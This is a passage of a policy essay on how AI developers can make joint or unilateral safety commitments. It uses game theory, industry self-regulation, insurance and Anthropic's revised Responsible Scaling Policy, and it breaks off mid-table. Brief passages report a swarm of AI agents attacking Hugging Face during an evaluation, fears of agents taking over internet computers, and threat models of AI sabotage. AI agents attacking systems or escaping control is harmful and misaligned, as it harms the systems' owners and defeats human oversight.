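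That total is right only if the blocked fraudsters give up. If half of the 72 blocked attempts move to the outsider's model, the total is 64, and if all of them move, it is 100 again. A summation risk therefore becomes a weakest-link risk when users can switch easily and the outsider's model is good enough for the job. If a drafter overlooks this, the members' own misuse figures will improve while the total harm stays the same.

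Weakest-link risks require more members, but they can also make developers more willing to do their part. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play weakest-link games and "best-shot" games, in which only the largest contribution counts. Theory predicts the least free-riding in the weakest-link game, because players who slack lower the protection for everyone, including themselves, and the most in the best-shot game. The experiments strongly confirmed both predictions. Some safety research resembles the best-shot game, because one laboratory's discovery can protect every company, and each can wait for another to make it.

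The encouraging result for weakest links depends on the players having similar stakes. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, find that identical players don't need an agreement, although in an all-or-nothing case such as the stag hunt they still need confidence in one another. Players who differ need an agreement, and it fails unless some members can make transfers (payments or other help) to others. A careful developer may therefore get more safety by giving its filters and tests to the least careful developer than by improving its own safeguards.

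### Why the most valuable agreements can attract few members

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett asked what treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. In both of his models, when many countries share the resource, treaties achieve little more than countries acting separately. His 1998 paper contains a version simple enough to work through by hand.

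In AI terms, suppose there are five developers. Each one that holds back gives up 4 and provides 3 in safety to every developer, including itself. A developer that holds back alone ends up 1 worse off, but if all five hold back, each receives 15, gives up 4 and ends up 11 better off. The developers first decide whether to sign. The signers then jointly choose what is best for them as a group, and they always keep their word. The other developers carry on as before.

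With two signers, each signer gets 6 − 4 = 2 and each outsider gets 6. Neither signer will leave, because the other would then stop holding back and both would end up with 0. An outsider won't join, because it would get 9 − 4 = 5 instead of 6. The agreement therefore stays at two members, and the total gain is 22 out of a possible 55, even though nobody has broken a promise.

In Barrett's formula, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each developer, so a higher cost can raise the number of members.

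| Cost of restraint to each member | Stable membership | Total gain if all five held back | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 55 | 22 |
| 7 | 3 | 40 | 24 |
| 10 | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 13 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

When restraint requires little sacrifice compared with its benefits, two members are enough to make it worthwhile, and the other three can safely stay out. When the sacrifice is large, the members would abandon restraint if even one of them left, so all five stay, but they gain little from it.

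Barrett finds the same difficulty with punishment. Suppose a member cheats, and the others suspend their own restraint for one period while the cheat makes amends by holding back alone. If restraint has a cost of 4, each punisher gets 3 in that period. If they forgave the cheat immediately, each would get 2 in a group of two and 11 in a group of five. The other developer in a group of two would therefore punish the cheat, but the others in a group of five would prefer to forgive, and a developer tempted to cheat would know this.

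Having only a few frontier developers helps, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them will join. In the four-developer prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer that held back lost 3 and gave each of the four a benefit of 1. Three signers would only break even, so they would have no reason to continue without the fourth, and the prospect of the agreement collapsing could keep all four in. If the loss were 2.5 instead, three signers would still come out ahead, and the fourth could stay out. Barrett also assumes identical players, whereas a real developer with a lot to lose from a disaster may hold back whatever the others do.

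### Making membership worth more than staying out

Under a minimum-participation rule, an agreement takes effect only once a stated number of developers have signed. A company can then sign without risking being the only one to slow down, which makes the rule well suited to a stag hunt. The rule can also deter free-riding, but only if the signers would abandon the agreement when too few joined.

Suppose five developers each face a cost of 4, and their agreement takes effect only if all five sign. Signing appears to be worth 11 to each and refusing 0. But if four sign and the fifth holds out, the four would still get 8 each by going ahead. They would be tempted to drop the rule and write a new agreement, which would give the holdout 12. If the cost were 13 instead, the four would lose 1 each by going ahead, so their threat to abandon the agreement would be believable. Barrett observes that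 most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum, which suggests to him that minimum-participation rules usually help countries coordinate and do less to deter free-riders.

A developer can also publish its own pledge that binds only once enough others have made the same one. If Alder's pledge takes effect once four rivals are bound, and each rival's pledge has the same condition, every company waits for the others and no pledge takes effect. Alder can avoid this by counting rivals that have made a matching pledge, even if it does not yet bind them. The pledge should also define what counts as matching and state when the offer lapses. If these details are missing, companies can all declare support for restraint "if others do it too" without changing what they do.

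Some treaties also specify what happens when membership falls or a member cheats. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 between the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom, which signed for Canada. The treaty banned the hunting of seals at sea. If one party broke the ban and the parties couldn't agree on a remedy, any of them could end the whole treaty with nine months' notice. Since all four would lose from renewed open hunting, each had a strong reason to comply. Three agreements on controlling desert locusts lapse when fewer than three members remain, unless the last two choose to continue.

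The fur seal treaty also required Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, to give part of their annual harvest to Canada and Japan, which had given up hunting at sea. The 1957 version set the share at 15%. AI developers could use the same principle to compensate a company that gives up more than the others.

The remaining remedy is to reserve benefits for members. An industry's improved reputation is hard to reserve because outsiders share in it. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that companies also benefit from an association's lobbying without joining. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offered benefits that members could withhold from outsiders. It banned trade with non-members in those chemicals and in products containing them, and it set up a fund to help poorer members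 with their costs. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riders.

The protocol's benefits also exceeded its costs by an unusually large margin. According to the FAO chapter, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that taking part would cost the United States $21 billion and bring almost $3.6 trillion in benefits. Acting alone would still have brought about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Few AI developers could expect a similar return from slowing down alone, so copying the protocol's trade rules might not reproduce its membership.

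AI developers could share test suites, misuse warnings, computing contracts or access to large customers. If the risk is a weakest-link one, meaning that it depends on the least safe developer, withholding safety tools from an outsider would be self-defeating because it would make that developer less safe. Members should therefore give the safety tools to everyone and reserve commercial advantages for themselves, for example by persuading large customers to buy only from members. This may need clearance under competition law.

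### The developers most likely to stay outside

All six signers of the White House accord are American companies, so it binds no Chinese developer. How much an outsider matters depends on when its models will reach the capability threshold in question. If the members of an agreement hold back a dangerous model for six months to finish its safeguards, an outsider three months behind can release a comparable model with weak safeguards halfway through the delay. The members then lose customers as well as the protection the delay was meant to provide. An outsider nine months behind can't undo the delay, because it won't have a comparable model until after the delay ends.

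The drafter should measure this gap for the specific dangerous ability, because a developer can trail on general tests and still match the leaders in biology or hacking. The leading American companies are so close together that an agreement omitting any one of them gains little time. Amodei would limit a slowdown to the length of the American lead over Chinese projects. That lead shrinks by a month for every month that the members stop and those projects continue, so a pledge that relies on it needs a date for measuring it again.

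Separate American and Chinese agreements might be easier to negotiate than a single pact. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's discouraging result still applies with two agreements when there are many players. This finding carries over only loosely to a handful of AI developers, but it is a reason to check that each agreement would hold by itself. Benefits that American members reserve for one another also mean little to a company that sells mainly in China. Bringing such companies in probably requires involving the Chinese government, which did not sign the Paris call.

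Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users can run these models without filters, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people already have. A promise to "add safeguards or hold the model back" therefore burdens these companies more than their rivals. A closed developer can add a filter and continue selling, while an open-weight developer above the threshold may have to stop publishing, its only way of reaching users. Caparrós and Finus' result suggests that a group with such unequal burdens will need transfers. The members could, for instance, help an open-weight company offer its most dangerous models only through a controlled service.

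An agreement that lists today's companies by name won't cover developers that enter later. The members' restraint also makes entry more attractive, since a newcomer can sell what they are withholding. It is better to define membership by a capability threshold, invite any developer whose model reaches it, and make joining easy enough that the rules don't simply protect incumbents.

### What happened when chemical companies graded themselves

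Getting every developer to sign achieves little if they then break their commitments. The American chemical industry provides unusually good evidence on this. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public came to distrust the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

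The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for reducing pollution and graded their own progress each year. The association had not expelled any company for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the federal register of toxic emissions and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year. They scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, combined these into a score for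 each company, and tracked how the company scores changed.

The members began with worse scores than similar companies and then improved by 0.045 less each year, a gap of about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

This is only weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record over time, and members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies did. The firmer finding is that there is no evidence the programme made its members improve faster, even though the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

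King and Lenox attribute the result to the cover that membership gave poor performers. When good and bad performers belong to the same program, outsiders struggle to tell them apart, so poor performers have a reason to join and less reason to improve afterward. Lenox (2004) discusses both problems, adverse selection and moral hazard, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The frontier developers' safety frameworks run a similar risk where companies set their own thresholds and judge their own tests. Running the same test on every member's model and publishing the results would make it easier for outsiders to identify poor performers.

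The chemical industry later tightened its programme. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to its reply to the research, reported in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's later review, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), concludes that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

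### Why nuclear operators took inspections seriously

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's own safety body. They cite Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The title of his book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the operators' position well, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

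Several conditions helped INPO. There were few operators, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could also act when persuasion failed. INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

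AI developers are also few, and a disaster at one could damage them all, but they compete hard for customers. Without government oversight, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would start out closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. King and Lenox suggest that penalties should come from "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in its success. An AI standards body could move in that direction if its members agreed in advance to let it report failed assessments to regulators, major customers and insurers.

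### Punishing only those who promised

Penalties for members make staying out more attractive, so a drafter might prefer to penalise unsafe development by anyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches, starting from the same evolutionary model as *To regulate or not*.

Two developers race for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. Before they begin, each can offer to develop safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both do. A developer that commits and then cuts corners loses speed as a punishment. An institution may impose this punishment, or the rival may do so by giving up some of its own speed. A developer that declines to commit can take risks without penalty.

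| Chance of disaster, if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast | Penalties on all unsafe development | Penalties on pledge-breakers only |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Strong, cheap penalties stop risk-taking that benefits the developers | Developers that want to take risks decline to commit and go ahead |
| 33% to 78% | Much unsafe development continues when punishment is weak or costly | Usually less unsafe development, especially in the lower part of the range |
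| Above 78% | Safe development prevails | Safe development prevails |

Punishing only pledge-breakers is therefore the better policy in this model when nobody knows how large the risk is, or when the available punishments are weak. In the middle range, the policy works partly because developers willing to commit will race against any rival that refuses, so refusers can't free-ride. Safety results were similar in a version where these developers developed safely even against a refuser, so retaliation is only part of the explanation. If punishment is inefficient, some developers still commit and then cheat.

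The argument for exempting outsiders from penalties is much less convincing for catastrophic risks. In the model, a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's own winnings and harms nobody else, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking. The public would not accept a 30% chance of an epidemic. The model also includes only two developers per race. In a larger group, a member that races against one developer that refused to join is also racing against the members that kept their promises. Exempting outsiders makes most sense for risks that fall mainly on the developer itself, or for summation risks, where partial membership still does some good.

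Any penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. If skipping tests earns a company $60 million and assessors catch one violation in three, the penalty must exceed $180 million. A company embarrassed at an industry meeting is unlikely to lose that much.

### Insurance as a private penalty

An insurer can put financial pressure on AI developers that a trade association can't. It can charge a careless developer more, require particular tests as a condition of cover, inspect the company, and refuse to pay after gross negligence. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that these powers could make frontier AI safer under the right conditions. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the idea, but he also sets out how it can fail.

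Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. It reduces harm only when the insurer's pressure to take precautions outweighs this effect, which is more likely when the company already had too little reason to be careful. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe in full has little financial reason to prevent the damage beyond what it could pay for, but an insurer that covers some of that damage has a reason to insist on precautions. Critics reply that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers, or encourage box-ticking that reduces liability without reducing danger.

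Trout proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it had set up for itself alone. He doesn't expect the market to produce this arrangement by default. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and so would want the others inspected, which would recreate some of the dependence nuclear operators have on one another. A single insurer would also have no competitor to undercut.

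This could work well against members that cheat, if the penalty comes quickly. A higher premium at the next annual renewal would do little to deter a developer that expects to win the market in two months by skipping its tests. The policy would need to let the insurer raise the premium or suspend cover as soon as an assessor finds a breach.

Insurance puts much less pressure on developers outside the mutual. It affects them only if the law requires cover, or if their lenders or customers refuse to deal with uninsured developers, and a foreign company that gives its model away may face none of these constraints. Also, if a disaster would cost far more than the mutual could pay, neither the insurer nor the developer, which would already be bankrupt, has a financial reason to care about the losses above the limit of the cover.

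## Deciding what to promise alone and what only with others

A developer that is ready to restrain itself still has to decide whether to promise to stop regardless of what others do or only if they stop too. It can also promise a modest set of safeguards unconditionally and recommend more demanding ones for the whole industry.

| Design | What it offers | Main way it fails | How the failure shows |
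|---|---|---|---|
| Stop regardless of rivals | Everyone knows in advance what the company will do | The company rewrites the promise, or avoids concluding that it applies | Test results stay inconclusive while the models keep improving |
| Stop if rivals stop | The company can't fall behind a careless rival | Every company waits for the others | Executives endorse restraint, but training plans stay the same |
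| Unconditional floor, with the rest left to the industry | The company can keep its word in any market | The floor only describes what the company already does | The floor stays where it is while the models become more dangerous |

In its first safety framework, Anthropic came close to promising to stop regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a minimum standard, and the debate that followed covered most of the arguments for and against each approach.

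### The pause promise and what replaced it

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of safeguards that the company needed to have ready as its models became more capable. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

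Anthropic could get out of the promise by revising the policy, and an escape clause also allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. That clause made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause promise and divided its safeguards into two lists. One covers what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the other what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Four smaller revisions have followed, and the latest in the changelog, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps the two lists.

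| Capability threshold | What Anthropic promises alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep or strengthen its existing ASL-3 protections, such as misuse filters, access controls and security measures | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
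| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security that can stop thieves backed by a state |
| Enough access and autonomy for an AI system to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its own monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
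| Automating AI research | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test the models' alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments that state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for non-novel weapons and sabotage anyway. The gap between what it promises alone and what it recommends for the whole industry is widest for novel weapons and automated research, where the recommended security would be hardest for one company to achieve.

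Anthropic gave up promises about future models, though it didn't lower any existing safeguard. The old policy required the company to show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped this requirement and kept only a higher threshold for automated research.

Anthropic added two kinds of document in return. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which gives its view of the overall danger and covers some models it uses only internally. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

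### When Anthropic says it would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. In one, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

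In the other situation, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until, as far as it can tell, its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. It also counts if AI progress speeds up to two years' worth in one year, plausibly in large part because AI has automated the research. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 9-fold in a normal year and would grow 81-fold at double the pace. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't meet the threshold if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown from other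 causes.

The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That brief account doesn't establish that any model has reached the highly capable level.

The two promises don't cover a close race that includes a careless developer. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models. Two of the rivals can show that they have contained the risk, but the third can't. Neither promise then requires Anthropic to wait, because it has no significant lead and one of its competitors isn't careful.

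Missing evidence has the same effect, because each promise applies only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. If they keep their work secret, Anthropic has no duty to delay. A drafter could reverse this default by requiring the company to delay unless it has evidence that a rival is being careless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has argued against this. He thinks it could commit the company to a very costly pause that nobody considers a good idea, only because it couldn't learn enough about its competitors.

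Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. This leaves the decision with its managers, so rivals can't rely on a pause when making their own plans.

Anthropic also has a duty to match rivals' better safeguards, regardless of how capable the model is. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has significantly better protection against one of its priority risks, and it could adopt that protection at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, though it doesn't have to delay a model in the meantime. The duty would cover a better misuse filter, but probably not withholding a model for six months, because of the cost. It is still useful to copy, since a rival's good conduct triggers it and a company can keep it even in a close race.

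### Why Anthropic gave up the pause promise

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Zvi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, making the point more bluntly: "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

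This resembles the position of the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example, which lost by slowing down while its rival kept racing. But that firm lost profit, whereas Anthropic claims that the world would be less safe. That claim depends on its models and research improving on its rivals' enough to outweigh the danger it adds. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Its argument is strongest against a long or open-ended stop, because a company with a lead of several months could pause for two weeks and still be at the frontier.

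Another reason is that burdensome requirements can discourage a company from admitting that they apply. Williams and Freund explain that reaching a higher threshold under the old policy would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The public could then be misled about the risk.

The temptation matters because test results are often unclear. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

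A manager with results like these would readily declare the threshold reached if that meant a month of extra work on a filter, but would have a strong reason to order another test if it meant a year without a new model. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 without being certain that its models required them, and says it could do so at reasonable cost. A drafter can also reduce the temptation to delay, without giving up the consequence, by having an outside assessor decide when a model has reached the threshold.

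Anthropic also doubted that it could keep the old promise. The most demanding security standard defined by RAND, a research organisation, aims to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers that standard currently impossible and expects developers would need help from the national security community to meet it. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

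Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, because staff will work towards a target they think they can hit. Some early evidence supports this. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters as effectively as all the outside hackers in its bug bounty programme combined, and was moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished on 6 October 2026, after building an automated system and comparing the results.

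Anthropic itself set this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and the goal didn't require it to hold back a product. A soft goal can evidently get safety work done, but we can't tell from this example whether one would delay a release the company badly wanted to make.

### What the critics think it cost

Zvi accepts that admitting the change openly was better than quietly breaking the promise later. He still considers the change a breach of a promise that people had relied on. Their trust matters because companies and governments will need to believe one another's promises to slow down together.

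Much of the dispute concerns how binding Anthropic's staff had said the old policy was. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. Hubinger later replied that he had only been explaining what the conditions were, and had not claimed that they would never change.

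Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, argued that Anthropic had used how firm the policy seemed to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He also thought the company had used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but conceded that many employees had presented the commitments as much firmer than they turned out to be. He called that poor judgement, including on his own part.

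This kind of damage can also affect future agreements. The developers in the stag hunt had to be about 91% sure that each rival would slow down before they would do so themselves. After a company withdraws one promise, rivals may struggle to be that sure of its next one, even if they think it had good reasons.

Habryka agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he thinks was unworkable and should never have been published. He still wants the company to answer for breaking it. These positions are compatible, and together they suggest that a drafter should be most careful before publishing a promise, because afterwards both keeping a bad promise and breaking it have serious drawbacks.

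In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed its new policy among his complaints. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions as a reason to trust the company, including delaying the model Mythos, filtering biological requests aggressively and clashing with the Defense Department. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi agrees that these choices came at substantial cost. They are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but they help a rival less than a reliable promise would, because the rival can't know in advance when Anthropic will do it again.

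Critics also think that the company gave up a chance to influence others. A pause by a leading developer would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted governments and rivals to act, a possibility Williams and Freund also take seriously. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter on LessWrong whom Zvi quotes, objected to treating political will as a fact that companies can't change. If competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon useful protections, McInnis wrote, its leaders should have been saying so as loudly as possible and telling the public that a pause was desirable.

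Karnofsky expected a pause to have the opposite effect. He thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that stopped alone would look alarmist, and some developers close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also argued that a call for restraint is more persuasive from a company that is winning. These are predictions about how particular people would react, and neither side could test them unless a leading company paused for a long time.

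Chris Painter of METR raised a different problem. Under the old policy, people could notice when a model reached a threshold. Without such thresholds, he warned, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Risk Reports will help with this only if readers compare each one with earlier ones.

### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then became more positive. They reduce Anthropic's choice to three options:

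- It could have kept the pause promise and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind and, in the company's view, losing its ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. It would then have had an incentive to argue that the risk it was adding was small even when it wasn't.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, which is what it did.

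They prefer the option Anthropic chose because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They had already doubted that it would ever pause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since doing so will now attract less attention. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports.

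Their most useful criticism is that Anthropic promised too little on its own. It could have promised a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum budget for the goals in its Roadmap, or required its board to approve every model above a certain capability. None of these would depend on what a rival does, and outsiders could check them more easily than a promise to try hard. Anthropic does require approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but only when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

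Outside checks are also limited. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. Otherwise, the company sets its own goals and judges for itself whether it has met them.

Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign hard for a collective solution. Anthropic has since campaigned more. By June 2026 Amodei was calling for the government to block dangerous AI systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November he proposed letting regulators stop internal training as well as commercial releases. Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would also have overridden significant parts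 of state law.

### Promises to help, and to stop if everyone stops

A developer can also make a promise that would help another developer slow down. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

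A promise like this could make restraint much safer for the leader, which would have one fewer rival waiting to overtake it. But OpenAI decides whether the other project shares its values and is close enough to success, and it has a commercial reason to decide no on both. The other project would also have to accept the help. The promise may fail without a visible breach, because OpenAI could keep deciding that no rival qualifies.

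Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety applies when it is well ahead, while OpenAI has a promise that applies when it is behind a project it trusts. The leading American companies are so close together that neither promise restrains them much.

In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." That is a fair objection to any condition that requires unanimity. A drafter can answer it by making the pledge depend only on named rivals whose models could undo the benefit of a slowdown, so that a distant or minor developer can't release everyone else from the commitment.

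Employees of AI developers can ask for joint action, as some did in a joint letter in July 2026, but they can't commit their companies to it because they don't control what those companies train or release. Such letters can still change what executives expect. If employees at several rival companies want the same restraint, each company has less reason to fear that slowing down will drive its researchers to a competitor.

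### Amodei's three steps and who endorsed them

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei sorted his proposals by how many others had to take part. Anthropic accepted the first step, embedded evaluators, alone. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries would together set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress, and he thought they would need government support to do so. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He didn't think the steps had to come strictly in that order.

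Amodei gave two reasons for acting then. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. He said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that current models would give researchers something useful to study during an extra year or two.

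Most of the replies were short. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* quotes Altman and Musk, and TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports the reactions of Hassabis and President Trump.

| Person | Response | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier"; on evaluators, "we will do the same" | A promise to match the evaluator step, and support for pacing in general |
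| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | General agreement, with no step named |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Posted his agreement | General agreement |
| Donald Trump | "whoever wins with AI wins" | Dismissed the concerns |

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Only Altman's reply included a specific promise, to admit evaluators, and it matched the step Anthropic had already taken alone. This gives some support to the critics who thought visible restraint could move rivals. The support is limited because admitting evaluators demands far less of a company than a pause does, and announcing that it will admit them demands even less.

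Anthropic also had a commercial reason to speak up. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an analyst told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for its "safety credibility". A self-interested promise can still be a good one, and may be easier for a company to keep. But because Anthropic had this incentive, the essay alone is weak evidence of what it would give up.

The six-week delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November is better evidence of that, and none of its promises about competitors appears to have required it. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without a rigid promise. But the delay had a weakness as a way of influencing rivals. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, so competitors could not plan a matching delay or confirm that this one was real.

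The November proposals also include a promise of fixed length, which avoids some of the trouble with an open-ended pause. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and the obvious loophole is that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Anthropic also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Two weeks is a small part of a lead measured in months, so a company can wait that long alone. It needs its rivals to join a three-month wait, which could use up the whole lead.

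## Wording the clause that responds to a rival's weaker safeguards

A company that promises strict safeguards usually wants to be able to relax them if a rival offers the same dangerous ability with fewer protections. A competitor clause in its safety framework allows this, which makes forced escalation part of company policy. When the invented developer Cedar released a half-tested filter because Dogwood had released a weak one, Cedar went back on its own plan. With a competitor clause in its framework, Cedar could have presented the same release as following its rules.

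The clause also changes the argument inside the company. A manager who wants to match the rival no longer has to propose breaking or rewriting a public promise, and colleagues who want to keep the safeguard may have to explain why the company isn't using an exemption it gave itself. The wording largely determines how easily those colleagues lose the argument.

### How the companies worded it

The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of thirteen organisations in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The first three used the most explicit wording.

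| Framework | What allows a change | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop | Loosen its own restrictions | Consult government authorities first |
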